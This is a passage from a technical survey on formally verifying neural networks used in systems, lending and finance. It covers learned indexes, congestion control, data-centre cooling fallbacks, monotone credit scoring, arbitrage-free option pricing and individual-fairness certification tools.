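| Application | Effort until the proof succeeded | Counterexamples the unverified network predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
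| Mindspore (training an image classifier) | A few iterations | 0% |
| Solr (search) | Tens of iterations | 82.3% |
| MySQL (database) | A few hundred iterations | 12.5% |

The verified networks predicted all the counterexamples correctly, but Ouroboros had added those counterexamples to their training data, which gave them an advantage in this comparison. Accuracy on ordinary test data is more informative, and it was about 3 per cent higher with verification. The team left out the web server Nginx, whose response times were almost constant, and the data store Redis, for which training did not converge, possibly because its response times correlated only weakly with the measurements.

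It is unclear which inputs the proof for Solr covers. According to the paper's text, the predicted time must rise with storage stalls and disk activity, but its table of specifications lists storage stalls and processor time.

A specification can also include impossible inputs. Linux reports the share of time in which at least one task waits for storage and the share in which all tasks do. The second share can never exceed the first, but a specification that lets each vary freely allows it to, so some counterexamples may describe states that no machine can be in. Ouroboros needs a correct answer for every counterexample, and nobody can measure a response time for these states.

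### A sender that should not slow down

Congestion control sets how fast a computer sends data over a shared network. Sending too fast makes packets queue up and get lost, while sending too slowly leaves capacity unused. Aurora, a neural network trained by trial and error for this task, takes recent measurements and outputs a change in the sending rate. The measurements include the latency gradient g, which is positive when delays are growing, and the latency ratio r, which compares the current delay with the lowest one observed.

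When g is close to 0 and r is close to 1, packets are not queuing. The property can then be written as

for all x, if |g_i| ≤ δ and r_i ≤ 1 + δ in every recent interval i, then N(x) ≥ 0,

where x contains all the measurements and δ is a small tolerance. The formula doesn't require the sender to speed up, because the connection may be exactly full with no queue yet.

Chaudhary and colleagues describe a failure, found by Eliyahu and colleagues, in which Aurora under some conditions kept reducing its sending rate to the minimum and then stayed there, although the network was in excellent condition. The formula above forbids the reductions, but it doesn't rule out staying at the minimum, because a sender that is already there and always outputs 0 satisfies it. The formula also forbids a single reduction that the sender soon reverses, which does little harm. Users care about the sending rate over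 time, which is a closed-loop property, so verifying it requires a model of how the connection responds.

### What the competition shows

The verification competition's NN4Sys benchmark contains networks for such tasks. Ladner and colleagues list two learned indexes, four cardinality estimators and five networks that choose the quality of a video stream. The specifications limit the prediction error or require monotonicity. The benchmark does not include congestion control. It had 194 queries in both 2025 and 2026.

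| Tool | Proofs in 2025 | Proofs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 194 | 194 |
| vibecheck | did not compete | 184 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 163 |
| NeuralSAT | 120 | 121 |
| SobolBox | 107 | none listed |
| NNV | 17 | 31 |
| nnenum | 22 | 22 |

PyRAT's improvement is partly due to hardware, since it ran without a graphics processor in 2025 and with one in 2026.

No tool found a counterexample in either year, and α,β-CROWN's proofs imply that none exists. This benchmark, like the one for vision transformers, is therefore a poor test of soundness. SobolBox's 107 proofs deserve particular caution because, under one of the two scoring rules of 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted 437 SobolBox results on the main benchmarks that were wrong or lacked a counterexample.

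The networks are also simplified. A real learned index first chooses a model and then runs it. Verifiers handle this choice badly, so the benchmark's designers replaced the two stages with one larger network. The proofs therefore do not apply to an index of the original design. Lin and colleagues say more generally that current verifiers do not account for some characteristics of networks in computer systems.

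### Deriving the specifications from data

AutoSpec, the program by Jin and colleagues that derives specifications from examples, works as follows.

1. Train a decision tree on the examples. The tree asks a series of questions about single inputs, such as "is x₁ at most 0.5?", and chooses them so that examples with similar outcomes end up together.
2. Turn each end point of the tree into a box of inputs, using the answers that lead to it.
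3. Write a rule for each box. If the outcomes are categories, the network must output the most common one. If they are numbers, its output must lie within one standard deviation of their average in the box.
4. Calculate a statistical bound on how often the rule is right.

The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to be from the true average. With N examples, the true accuracy is at least

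observed accuracy − √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

with probability 1 − δ. For 50,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the deduction is 0.547 percentage points. An observed accuracy of 97 per cent thus guarantees at least 96.45 per cent.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because AutoSpec divides the errors inside a box by the number of all examples, including those outside it. Suppose a box contains 500 of the 50,000 examples and its rule is wrong for 250 of those 500. The observed accuracy is 99.5 per cent and the guaranteed accuracy is 98.95 per cent, although the rule is wrong half the time it applies. If only the 500 examples in the box counted, the gap between observed and guaranteed accuracy would grow from 0.55 to 5.5 points, and the guarantee would fall to 44.5 per cent.

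The inequality also assumes that the rule was fixed before anyone looked at the examples, but AutoSpec calculates the accuracy on the same data it used to build the boxes. The 95 per cent confidence applies to each rule separately, so in a set of 1,000 rules, the bound could be wrong for dozens.

The effect appeared in an experiment on choosing the beam of a radio antenna, a task with 4,096 inputs. All of AutoSpec's rules met their guaranteed accuracy on new data, but 57 per cent of the test examples broke the rules that covered them.

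### Learned rules against hand-written ones

Jin and colleagues compared AutoSpec with hand-written rules on one task, predicting the upload traffic at a mobile base station from the four previous values. The hand-written rules require the prediction to continue a steady trend. For example, on a scale from 0 to 9, the values 0, 2, 4 and 6 should lead to a prediction of 8.

| Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
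|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% |
| AutoSpec | 71.9% | 99.97% | 83.6% |
| Simple grid with ten intervals per input | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% |

Precision is the share of covered examples that obey the rules. Recall falls when the rules leave many examples uncovered, and the F1 score combines the two. AutoSpec's F1 score is about 50 per cent higher than that of the hand-written rules, which apply to only 41 per cent of the examples. A plain grid, whose boxes do not depend on the outcomes, scores higher still. The decision tree's advantage over the grid appears with more inputs. On an intrusion-detection task with 78 inputs, the grid method had not finished when the team stopped it after six hours, while AutoSpec produced rules that 99.96 per cent of the test examples obeyed.

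The F1 score treats precision and coverage as equally important, which is doubtful for a specification. A precision of 71.9 per cent means that the real traffic violates the rules 28 per cent of the time, so a network that predicted the traffic perfectly would fail verification. Many of these violations result from the choice of one standard deviation, since about a third of the values in a bell-shaped distribution lie further from the average than that. The hand-written rules cover less but are more often right, so they are the better choice for a requirement that a network must meet.

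The learned rules were still useful for finding suspicious behaviour. A verifier checked a small traffic-prediction network against them and found an input where past traffic rises steadily but the network predicts a sharp drop. An engineer can see that this prediction is odd without trusting the rule it violates.

### Do learned rules preserve old mistakes?

A specification learned from a system's behaviour may turn faults in that behaviour into requirements. Pensieve, a network that chooses video quality, systematically avoided two bitrates, and other researchers improved its performance by getting it to use them. Rules learned from Pensieve's original decisions would have prohibited this improvement.

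How serious this is depends on where the examples come from. In the traffic task, the outcomes are measurements of what happened next, so the rules can reflect noise or an unusual period but not anyone's bad decisions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or biased data can produce false rules, and that the guarantees may not hold when conditions differ from those in the data. In congestion control, the examples are an existing program's decisions, and nobody has labelled the bad ones.

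Chaudhary and colleagues reduce the problem by learning from several older, hand-written programs at once. Their tool, SpecTRA, allows the network any output that at least one of these programs chose in a similar situation, and it ignores situations in which the programs together chose every possible output. If some programs raised the sending rate and the rest kept it constant, the network may do either, but it may not lower the rate. The network may therefore copy a mistake made by one program, but it is required to do so only if all the programs make the same mistake.

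The rules also forbid a network from doing anything that none of the older programs would have done, even if it is better. This is a drawback because developers use a network in the hope of outperforming those programs, so Chaudhary and colleagues present their rules as guidance rather than strict requirements.

A violation of a learned specification shows engineers a situation in which the network departs from established practice. Learned specifications can also help them compare two networks with similar performance, or check that retraining has not changed a network's behaviour in unexpected places. A proof that a network obeys these specifications shows that it behaves conventionally, which is weaker than showing that it behaves correctly.

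### Cooling

There seem to be no published proofs about the networks that control data-centre cooling, even though a cooling mistake can shut down or damage the machines. Operators rely instead on hard limits and a fallback controller.

In 2018, Google and DeepMind described a system that controls data-centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible settings of the cooling equipment would affect energy use. The system discards settings whose predicted effects are too uncertain or that break the operators' safety limits, and sends the best of the rest to the data centre. The local control system checks them against its own limits before applying them. If something goes wrong, conventional rules take over, and operators can also switch to them at any time.

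Limits on individual settings are not enough, because the air can continue to warm up after the fallback takes over. The switch has to happen early enough. Suppose the temperature must never exceed T_max, it can rise by at most r degrees per minute under any setting within the limits, a monitor checks it every τ minutes, and the fallback needs d minutes to stop the rise. The monitor should switch to the fallback as soon as

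temperature > T_max − r(τ + d).

The reasoning is the same as for the braking car. The term rτ allows for the temperature rise until the next check, and rd for the rise until the fallback takes effect. With a limit of 27 °C, a maximum rise of 0.5 °C per minute, a check every minute and a fallback that takes four minutes, the monitor must switch to the fallback when the temperature is above 24.5 °C.

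This argument holds for any network, even a badly trained one, so nobody has to verify the network or repeat a proof after retraining it. The argument does depend on the sensors, the fallback and the assumed maximum temperature rise, which a broken pump could invalidate. A poor network will also trigger the fallback often and save little energy, and a cautious threshold rules out some efficient settings. The machines are protected without a proof that the network itself keeps the temperature below the threshold, but such a proof would show that the fallback is rarely needed.

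## Can a credit or pricing model be certified to respond in the right direction?

Monotonicity is a partial check for the networks that manage data centres, but a central requirement in lending, because an applicant should not look safer for having missed more payments. If a model broke this rule, the lender could hardly justify its decisions, and some applicants could improve their scores by running up debt. Yew Lee Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, writes that validation teams would reject a scorecard in which heavier use of credit lowers the estimated risk, however well it fits the data.

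It is less clear whether the rules require monotonicity in every input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) states that regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring. Tan's companion study, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), calls the strict version a normative choice rather than a regulatory mandate, and notes that lenders usually constrain scorecard features instead of every raw input.

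### The property and an example

As for resource allocation, the specification compares two inputs. Here they are applicants who share all other features s and differ only in x, a feature that should raise the risk score:

for all s, x and x′, if x ≤ x′, then N(x, s) ≤ N(x′, s).

For a feature that should lower the risk, such as income, the last inequality points the other way.

An equivalent condition is that the slope of the score, ∂N/∂x, is at least zero wherever it exists. The difference between two applicants' scores is the sum of the rises and falls on the network's linear pieces between them, so the score cannot fall if no piece slopes downwards. Checking the slope requires only one copy of the network, instead of the two needed to compare applicants.

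Suppose a network computes a risk score from the debt ratio d, the share of income that goes into debt payments:

f(d) = ReLU(d) − 1.5·ReLU(d − 0.6), with 0 ≤ d ≤ 1.

The slope is 1 below d = 0.6 and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 above it. The score rises to 0.6 at d = 0.6 and then falls to 0.4 at d = 1, so an applicant who spends all income on debt gets the same score as one who spends 40 per cent. Tests with ratios below 0.6 would show nothing wrong, and a lender's records may contain few applicants with higher ratios.

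A verifier can represent each neuron by a variable z that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. The slope is then z₁ − 1.5z₂, and the verifier minimizes it. Setting z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1 would give −1.5, but no input produces that combination, because a ratio above 0.6 is also above 0. The minimum is therefore −0.5, with both neurons active, which refutes the specification. For example, two applicants with ratios d = 0.6 and d′ = 1 violate it.

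With several features, a simple check is to plot the score against each feature while holding the others at one applicant's values. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) show in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* that this check can mislead. They trained a network on COMPAS, a data set about criminal reoffending, and found a person for whom all the plots rose as they should. A second person, identical except for lower values on the features that should raise the score, got a higher risk score.

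A small function shows how this can happen. Let p and q be two risk factors between 0 and 1, and let

g(p, q) = p + q + 5·ReLU(0.5 − p − q).

For an applicant with p = q = 1, both plots rise steadily from 1 to 2, because the ReLU is inactive whenever p or q is 1. But an applicant with p = q = 0 scores 2.5, so the network gives the best possible applicant a higher risk score than the worst. Checking one feature at a time would be enough only if the check covered every combination of the other features' values.

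### How hard the check is

Wurm proves that checking whether a ReLU network is monotonic is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard in the worst case as checking the output bounds that robustness certification relies on. As with other specifications, a given violation is easy to confirm, but proving that none exists can take a long time.

Like the earlier proof for Reluplex's problem, this one encodes a logical puzzle as a network, here g(z) with values between 0 and 1. If the puzzle has no solution, g is 0 everywhere, and if it has one, g reaches 1 at the solution. Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and builds the network

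N(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t).

If the puzzle has no solution, N is always 0 and so is monotone in t. If it has a solution, the output at that z falls from 1 to 0 as t rises. Checking monotonicity therefore solves the puzzle. Wurm points out that this result was already known for ReLU networks from earlier work on rules extracted from networks. The new construction also extends to other activation functions, including the smooth sigmoid, for which the problem is at least as hard and probably harder.

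Verifying monotonicity and verifying local robustness are equally hard in the worst case, but the effort can differ in practice. Liu and colleagues consider monotonicity more challenging because it has to hold for every combination of income, debt and payment history, whereas a local robustness query covers only a small region. But credit networks can be tiny compared with those that process images.

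### Train, check and train again

Liu and colleagues leave the network's design free and repeat two steps until a proof succeeds.

1. Train the network with a penalty for negative slopes. The program measures the slopes at 1,024 random inputs, which it draws afresh for each training step.
2. Compute the lowest slope anywhere in the input range with Gurobi, using switches as in the example. If it is at least 0, stop. Otherwise multiply the weight of the penalty by ten and return to step 1.

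Gurobi can stop before it finds the exact minimum slope, because a lower bound of at least 0 is enough to complete the proof. Training has to aim for slopes slightly above zero, because with a target of exactly zero the lowest slope always ended up just below it.

For a network with two layers and 100 neurons in the first, the check took less than four seconds on a computer with 48 processor cores. Deeper networks would need too many switches, so Liu and colleagues divide them into blocks of two layers and prove each block monotone. This proves the whole network monotone, because a chain of monotone functions is monotone, but it also rejects networks in which one block reverses a direction and the next reverses it back. The training therefore penalises violations of monotonicity in each block separately.

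The main credit test used about half a million loans that the platform Lending Club issued between 2007 and 2015. The network had to predict defaults from 28 features. The predicted risk had to rise with the number of bankruptcies and the debt-to-income ratio, and fall with credit score, income and length of employment. The certified network classified 65.2 per cent of the test loans correctly, compared with 63.7 per cent for boosted decision trees with monotone constraints. The features included information about the latest payments, which a lender would not have when deciding on an application, so the test only roughly represents that decision.

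### Correct each prediction

*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to correct the output of a trained network, which may violate monotonicity, each time it is used. For each applicant, a solver searches all hypothetical applicants who are no riskier on the monotone features and identical on the rest. If any of them has a higher risk score, the system outputs the highest such score instead. The corrected function is called the upper envelope of the network.

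In the debt example, the upper envelope follows f up to d = 0.6 and then stays at 0.6. A lower envelope instead takes the lowest score among riskier applicants, so it equals d up to 0.4 and then stays at 0.4. Both are monotone, but the lower one gives a debt ratio of 40 per cent the same score as one of 100 per cent. The team picks whichever envelope fits the training data better.

Searching around one applicant is much easier than searching for any violating pair. On a data set of car fuel consumption, the correction took a few seconds per prediction, while finding the worst pair for a single feature took 48.29 minutes. A few seconds would be acceptable for a mortgage but not for approving a card payment. The guarantee also depends on the solver finishing its search every time, so the lender has to deploy and maintain a solver as well as a network.

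The corrections reduced accuracy very little. On the income data set, the closest of the four to lending, accuracy stayed at 84 per cent. Sivaraman and colleagues also tried adding the counterexamples to the training data, as Ouroboros does for database indexes. This removed 62 per cent of the counterexamples on average and often improved accuracy, but it gives no guarantee without the envelope.

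### Build monotonicity into the network

If all weights are non-negative and no activation function ever decreases, the network is monotone. With ReLUs, it is also convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. Each further missed payment would then have to add at least as much risk as the one before, so the network could not learn that the first missed payment matters more than the tenth.

Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, solve this by giving some neurons a ReLU-like function, some its mirror image, which flattens out at the top instead of the bottom, and some a function that flattens out at both ends. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that the third type is unnecessary. Four layers that alternate between ReLUs and their mirror images can approximate any monotone function. They also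 remove the restriction on the weights by computing each layer as

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones, and σ is the ReLU. The second term also rises with x, because σ(−x) falls and its weights are negative.

*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) limits the network's slope instead. If the slope is never below −λ, adding λx to the output makes it monotone in x.

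| Method | What it guarantees | Accuracy | Time for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and check (Liu and colleagues) | The finished network is monotone over the stated input range | 65.2% on loans | Under 4 seconds per check for 100 neurons, plus any retraining |
| Correct each prediction (Sivaraman and colleagues) | Every corrected output is monotone, if the solver finishes | 84% on incomes, unchanged | A few seconds per prediction |
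| Build it in (Runje and Shankaranarayana) | Monotone for all inputs and all possible weights | 65.3% on loans | None |
| Build it in (Sartor and colleagues) | The same | 65.4% on loans | None |

The differences on the loan data are too small to rank the methods. With about 70,000 test loans, chance alone can move an accuracy of 65 per cent by 0.2 points, and Runje and Shankaranarayana averaged only the best five of ten training runs. The difference in size is more striking, with 177 parameters in their network and 8,502 in the certified one. None of the loan comparisons includes a network trained without the constraint, so they do not show how much monotonicity reduces accuracy. Tan's companion study measured this loss on artificial data and found it to be below 0.0017 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. But the rules that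 generated those data were monotone, which favours the constraint.

Building monotonicity in seems the best choice for a new credit model. This needs no verifier, loses no measurable accuracy compared with the other methods, and keeps the model monotone after retraining. However, a verifier can accept networks that simple sign rules would reject. In one network certified by Liu and colleagues, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotone feature to the output had a negative product of weights. A verifier is also the only option for a lender assessing a finished network from someone else.

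*Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) applies the approach of Liu and colleagues to a simpler credit model, which adds up the outputs of a separate small network for each feature. The effect of one feature does not depend on the others, so one plot per feature shows the whole model. But a purely additive model cannot learn that debt matters more when income is low.

### What lenders already have

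Many lenders can already guarantee monotonicity without a neural network. They summarise a customer's history in figures that never fall when the underlying amounts rise, such as the highest balance or the number of late payments, and feed these to boosted trees with monotone constraints. Tan points out that this whole pipeline is monotone, so the useful comparison is with a monotone model that learns its summaries instead of using hand-made ones.

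Tan's network reads the history month by month and keeps two numbers. With x_t as the exposure in month t, such as the balance, they are

e_t = αe_(t−1) + g₁(x_t) and m_t = max(m_(t−1), g₂(x_t)).

The first number tracks past exposure, with older months counting for less, and the second records the worst month. If g₁ and g₂ are increasing functions and α lies between 0 and 1, a higher balance in any month can't lower either number. A score that is an increasing function of the two final numbers is therefore monotone in each month's balance.

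On data from 458,913 American Express customers, the learned summaries did not measurably improve the final model when it could also use a large set of unconstrained features. When the model could use only monotone summaries, the learned ones raised the competition's accuracy score by 0.009 to 0.011 for randomly chosen customers. Tan also cites a credit bureau's patent on monotone recurrent networks, which suggests commercial interest in such guarantees.

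### Option prices without arbitrage

In option pricing, the required direction follows from an argument about free money. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike K, on a date called the maturity T. *Computing Volatility Surfaces using Generative Adversarial Networks with Minimal Arbitrage Violations* (2023) lists three conditions on the call price C(K, T), which are, in their non-strict form:

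∂C/∂K ≤ 0, ∂²C/∂K² ≥ 0 and ∂C/∂T ≥ 0.

The first condition holds because the right to buy at a lower price can't be worth less than the right to buy at a higher one. The third condition is that a longer-dated option can't be worth less than a shorter-dated one when strikes are measured relative to the forward price, which is the price agreed today for delivery at maturity.

The second condition requires prices to be convex in the strike. Suppose calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 cost 12, 8 and 3. These prices violate convexity because the middle price is higher than the average of the other two. A trader who buys one call with a strike of 90 and one with a strike of 110 pays 15, and receives 16 by selling two with a strike of 100, for a gain of 1 at the start. At maturity the combination pays nothing if the share is below 90 or above 110, and up to 10 in between. The trader cannot lose,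 so these prices allow arbitrage, a profit without risk. The second derivative of the call price with respect to the strike corresponds to the probability density of the future share price, so a violation amounts to a negative probability.

Traders usually quote an option by its implied volatility, the size of price fluctuations at which a standard formula reproduces the option's market price. A network can fill in the surface of implied volatilities between the few strikes and maturities that have quotes, but it does not learn by itself to avoid arbitrage. In *Volatility Surface Reconstruction using Deep Learning under No-Arbitrage Constraints* (2026), ordinary networks violated convexity, a no-arbitrage condition, at 43 to 45 per cent of grid points. The traditional SVI formula had almost no violations, but its error was 33 to 44 per cent larger than that of the best networks.

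Many developers add a penalty for violations to the training objective. Ackerer, Tagasovska and Vatter (2019), in *Deep Smoothing of the Implied Volatility Surface*, describe this as guaranteeing the absence of arbitrage, but a penalty only discourages violations at the points where the program measures it. *A Two-Step Framework for Arbitrage-Free Prediction of the Implied Volatility Surface* (2021) uses a dense grid to reduce the chance of missing a serious violation. This is a sensible test, but it doesn't prove that there are no violations.

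*Deep Local Volatility* (2020) compared penalising a network for violating no-arbitrage conditions with building those conditions into its architecture. The penalised network fitted prices much better but left occasional arbitrage opportunities, mostly at strikes far from the current share price, where few options trade and a trader might not be able to exploit them. Only the second approach was fail-safe, but it made the network too inflexible.

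**Compliance by design.** A newer design suggests that this loss came from the particular architecture used. *Arbitrage-Free Implied Volatility Surface Reconstruction via Additive Martingales* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the network output probability distributions instead of volatilities or prices.

1. The network reads nine quotes and outputs a distribution for the random change in the share price in each of 30 successive periods.
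2. The program combines the changes up to each maturity and rescales the result so that its average equals the forward price.
3. It computes the call price as the average payoff, and converts this into an implied volatility.

For any single outcome, a call's payoff falls with the strike and is convex in it, and an average with non-negative weights keeps both properties. A later maturity multiplies the price by another random factor with mean 1, which spreads the outcomes without changing their mean. This cannot lower the average of a convex payoff, so the third condition holds too. For example, if the price is certain to be 1 at the first maturity and equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2 at the second, a call with strike 1 is worth 0 at the first and 0.1 at the second.

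These arguments don't depend on the weights, so no training penalty is necessary. On ten sets of real option data, the method was about as accurate as its competitors, and an audit of 2,500 surfaces found no material violations. The program cuts off extreme price changes, which can leave a small error in the maturity condition, but Luo and colleagues prove a limit on that error. Owners may exercise most of the options in the data early, while the theorem applies to equivalent options without that right.

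A verifier could also check a pricing network after training. To prove that the price is convex in the strike, the specification would use three copies of the network and require that the price at the midpoint of two strikes never exceed the average of the prices at those two strikes. This condition is linear, so existing tools could handle it for a small ReLU network that outputs prices. There seem to be no published proofs of this kind. *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* (2025) tests a trained network by changing the strike and maturity of sample options, with a tolerance of five cents. Such a test can find violations but cannot rule them out.

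A model can satisfy all three conditions and still produce wrong prices. For example, if its estimate of crash risk is far too low, it could underprice insurance against crashes.

### Trading, hedging and risk models

Published research seems to contain almost no formally verified networks for trading or hedging, and only slightly more for risk measurement. The distributions of Luo and colleagues also yield crash probabilities and estimates of large losses. The design ensures that no probability is negative, but not that the probabilities are realistic.

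Some specifications would be easy to write. A bank that has sold a call option can hold shares to offset its risk, and under standard models it needs between zero and one share per option, and more as the share price rises. A verifier could check both requirements on a small hedging network. Meeting them would not limit the bank's losses, which depend on a whole sequence of price changes and trades. A closed-loop proof would cover that sequence, but it would need a limit on how far prices can move between trades. An aircraft's maximum speed and turn rate provide such a limit on its movement, but a share price can jump overnight by more than any limit a bank assumed. Ordinary code can cap the size of orders and positions whatever the network outputs, which may be another reason few people have tried to verify the network.

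### When monotonicity is the wrong demand

A verifier proves that a score moves in the specified direction, but it doesn't check whether that direction is right. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that their method can enforce monotonicity on features that should not have it, and that a monotone model can reproduce the original model's biases. Monotonicity is also a separate property from treating similar applicants alike.

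Some informative features have no fixed direction. A strongly fluctuating balance may indicate risk, but raising the balance in one month can make it fluctuate more or less, depending on the other months. Tan's strict rule therefore excludes volatility from the score. On the American Express data, excluding it lowered the competition metric by 0.009 to 0.011, about as much as the learned summaries raised it. Tan's main comparison model does include volatility, and Tan acknowledges that the model is therefore not provably monotone.

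The rule also prevents a model from taking trends into account. Suppose one customer's balance fell from $10,000 to $2,000 while another's stayed at $2,000. The first customer's balance was never lower than the second's, so a monotone model must rate the first customer as at least as risky, even if paying off a large debt is a good sign.

A monotonic model can still let one feature's effect depend on others, because monotonicity fixes the direction of an effect but not its size. A missed payment may therefore count for more in a recession. Tan let unemployment and house prices control how strongly the network weighs past exposure and how quickly that exposure's influence fades. The proof still holds because these figures don't depend on the individual borrower. Tan trained on mortgages from a boom and tested on mortgages from the financial crisis. Using the two figures as controls raised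 the AUC by 0.006 to 0.013 on the Freddie Mac loans used for confirmation. Adding them as ordinary inputs made the predictions worse on the Fannie Mae loans used for the first experiment.

A network with memory can still respond in the wrong direction if it keeps less of the past when the borrower's exposure is higher. Suppose it carries over 90 per cent of the past value when the new exposure is 0, but only 50 per cent when it is 1, and then adds the new exposure. With a past value of 10, the score is 9 at exposure 0 and 5 + 1 = 6 at exposure 1, so the higher exposure leads to the lower score.

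If a score should rise with an input over some ranges and fall over others, a lender can specify limits on the score instead of a direction. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) build a network as the difference of two monotone networks, A − B, so its output can both rise and fall as an input increases. For inputs between a lowest value l and a highest value h, the output must lie between A(l) − B(h) and A(h) − B(l). These bounds can be computed by running A and B at l and h, without propagating bounds layer by layer.

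The debt example already has this form, with A(d) = ReLU(d) and B(d) = 1.5·ReLU(d − 0.6). For d between 0 and 1, the limits are −0.6 and 1, while the true range is 0 to 0.6. Writing the same function with A(d) = min(d, 0.6) and B(d) = 0.5·ReLU(d − 0.6) gives the much tighter limits −0.2 and 0.6. Fingerhut and colleagues trained their networks to find such tight versions and came within 0.5 per cent of the best limits that any such split allows. They tested the method on mathematical functions and simulated physical systems, not on loans. A lender could use it to prove that a small change in debt never moves the score by more than a stated amount, even where the score may rise or fall.

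## Can a lending model be certified to treat similar applicants alike?

A monotone credit model never rewards an extra missed payment, but it may still refuse a woman and accept a man with the same finances. Individual fairness rules this out. In its strict form, two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age, must get the same decision. If s is the protected attribute and x stands for all the other features, the specification is

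for all x, s and s′, N(x, s) = N(x, s′),

where N is the decision, not the score behind it.

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, use a toy hiring network as an example. Its inputs are an interview score a from 1 to 5, sex s (0 for a woman, 1 for a man) and years of experience e from 0 to 5. It makes an offer if

0.2·ReLU(2a + 0.5s + 1.2e) − ReLU(−0.2a + 0.7s + 0.4e) > 0.

For a = 1 and e = 3, the left side is 0.12 for a woman and −0.48 for a man, so only the woman gets an offer and the pair is a counterexample. For a = 1 and e = 5, the network rejects both, which is fair by this definition. A network that rejected everyone would also satisfy the specification.

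Applicants hardly stop being similar because one earns a dollar more. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, therefore also define a looser form, in which each unprotected feature i may differ by up to a small amount ε_i:

if |x_i − x_i′| ≤ ε_i for every unprotected feature i, then N(x, s) = N(x′, s′).

More pairs now count as similar, so this specification is harder to satisfy, and much too hard over the whole input range. Suppose the incomes of similar applicants may differ by up to $1,000. A woman who earns $20,000 must then get the same decision as a man who earns $21,000, who must get the same decision as a woman who earns $22,000, and so on up the income scale. Only a model that ignores income can pass. Biswas and Rajan checked two sets of such specifications on 25 networks. They found violations in 21 networks for one set and 22 for the other, and the rest remained undecided.

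One solution is to apply the looser form only around actual applicants. Another is to compare scores instead of decisions and let them differ by a small amount. Katz and colleagues defined this condition as global robustness, and Wurm points out that the definition of individual fairness by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues is of this kind.

### Why the verifier needs two copies

A fairness query, unlike a local robustness query, has no fixed input with a known label. So with a single copy of the network, a verifier could only try to prove that all applicants get the same decision, and Kim and colleagues note that such a model would be useless. The verifier therefore needs two copies that receive the same x but different s, and must show that both outputs always fall on the same side of the threshold.

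As with global robustness, the second copy of the network and the wide input range make a proof slow to compute. When Biswas and Rajan gave the strict specification directly to the general-purpose solver Z3, with a 30-hour limit, it settled only one of the 25 networks. Wurm proves that, in the worst case, the problem is no harder than checking monotonicity or local robustness, so the extra difficulty is a practical one.

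Much of the difficulty comes from bounding the two copies of the network separately. For example, a network might output ReLU(x + 0.1s), where x lies between −5 and 5. Its output ranges from 0 to 5 when s = 0 and from 0 to 5.1 when s = 1, so separate bounds allow the two outputs to differ by as much as 5.1. For the same x, however, they differ by at most 0.1, because a ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs.

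*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea. Its verifier, SABRE, bounds the difference between each neuron's values on two inputs. If the bounds are too loose, SABRE splits the problem according to which value is larger, instead of whether a neuron is active. In a test on 817 global robustness problems, it settled more than methods that split on individual neurons did. The problems came from ACAS Xu and image classification, so its usefulness for lending models is untested.

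### From twenty neurons to ten thousand

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) introduced Libra, one of the first tools for the strict form. Libra works in three steps.

1. Divide the range of the unprotected features into boxes until each box has few unstable neurons. Set aside any box that would become too small.
2. In each remaining box, work backwards from "approve" and "refuse" to find the applicants who get each decision.
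3. Drop the protected attribute from both descriptions. If they now overlap, the attribute decides the outcome for the applicants in the overlap.

The boxes are independent, so many processors can share the work. On Adult, a set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, Libra analysed 99.9 per cent of the input range of a network with 20 hidden neurons in an hour and a half. For 320 neurons it analysed 24 per cent in almost ten hours, and for 1,280 it ran out of time at 13 hours. These percentages measure how much of the range Libra analysed, and the share it proved fair can be smaller. Narrower questions were much easier: for one small group, defined by age, race, type of employer, marital status and occupation, Libra certified 99.9 per cent of the range in seven minutes even for the largest network. It also analysed the whole range of a 20-neuron network trained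 on Japanese credit applications in about 17 minutes.

Fairify, the tool by Biswas and Rajan, also divides the input range into boxes. For each box, it removes the neurons that are always inactive there and passes the smaller network to Z3. The 25 test networks had 10 to 318 neurons. Sixteen came from Kaggle, a site for sharing data-science projects, and nine from earlier research. In 30 minutes per network, Fairify found violations in 19, left six undecided and proved none fair. With an hour each and smaller boxes, it found violations in three of those six.

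FairQuant, which uses bound propagation instead of a solver, has since outperformed it. For each box, FairQuant bounds the model's output once for each value of the protected attribute. If both ranges lie on the same side of the threshold, it certifies the box. If they lie on opposite sides, the model treats everyone in the box unfairly. Otherwise, FairQuant halves the box and tries again, up to 20 times.

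The hiring example has 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. The first split certifies the 12 pairs with interview scores of 4 or 5, and the second certifies the six with a score of 3, for a total of 18 pairs, or 60 per cent. Checking every pair by hand shows that 24, or 80 per cent, are fair, so the certified share is a lower limit on the share of fair pairs.

| Data set | People and features | Networks | Biswas and Rajan, 30 minutes each | Kim and colleagues: networks with a counterexample | Share of input range certified | Time per network |
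|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
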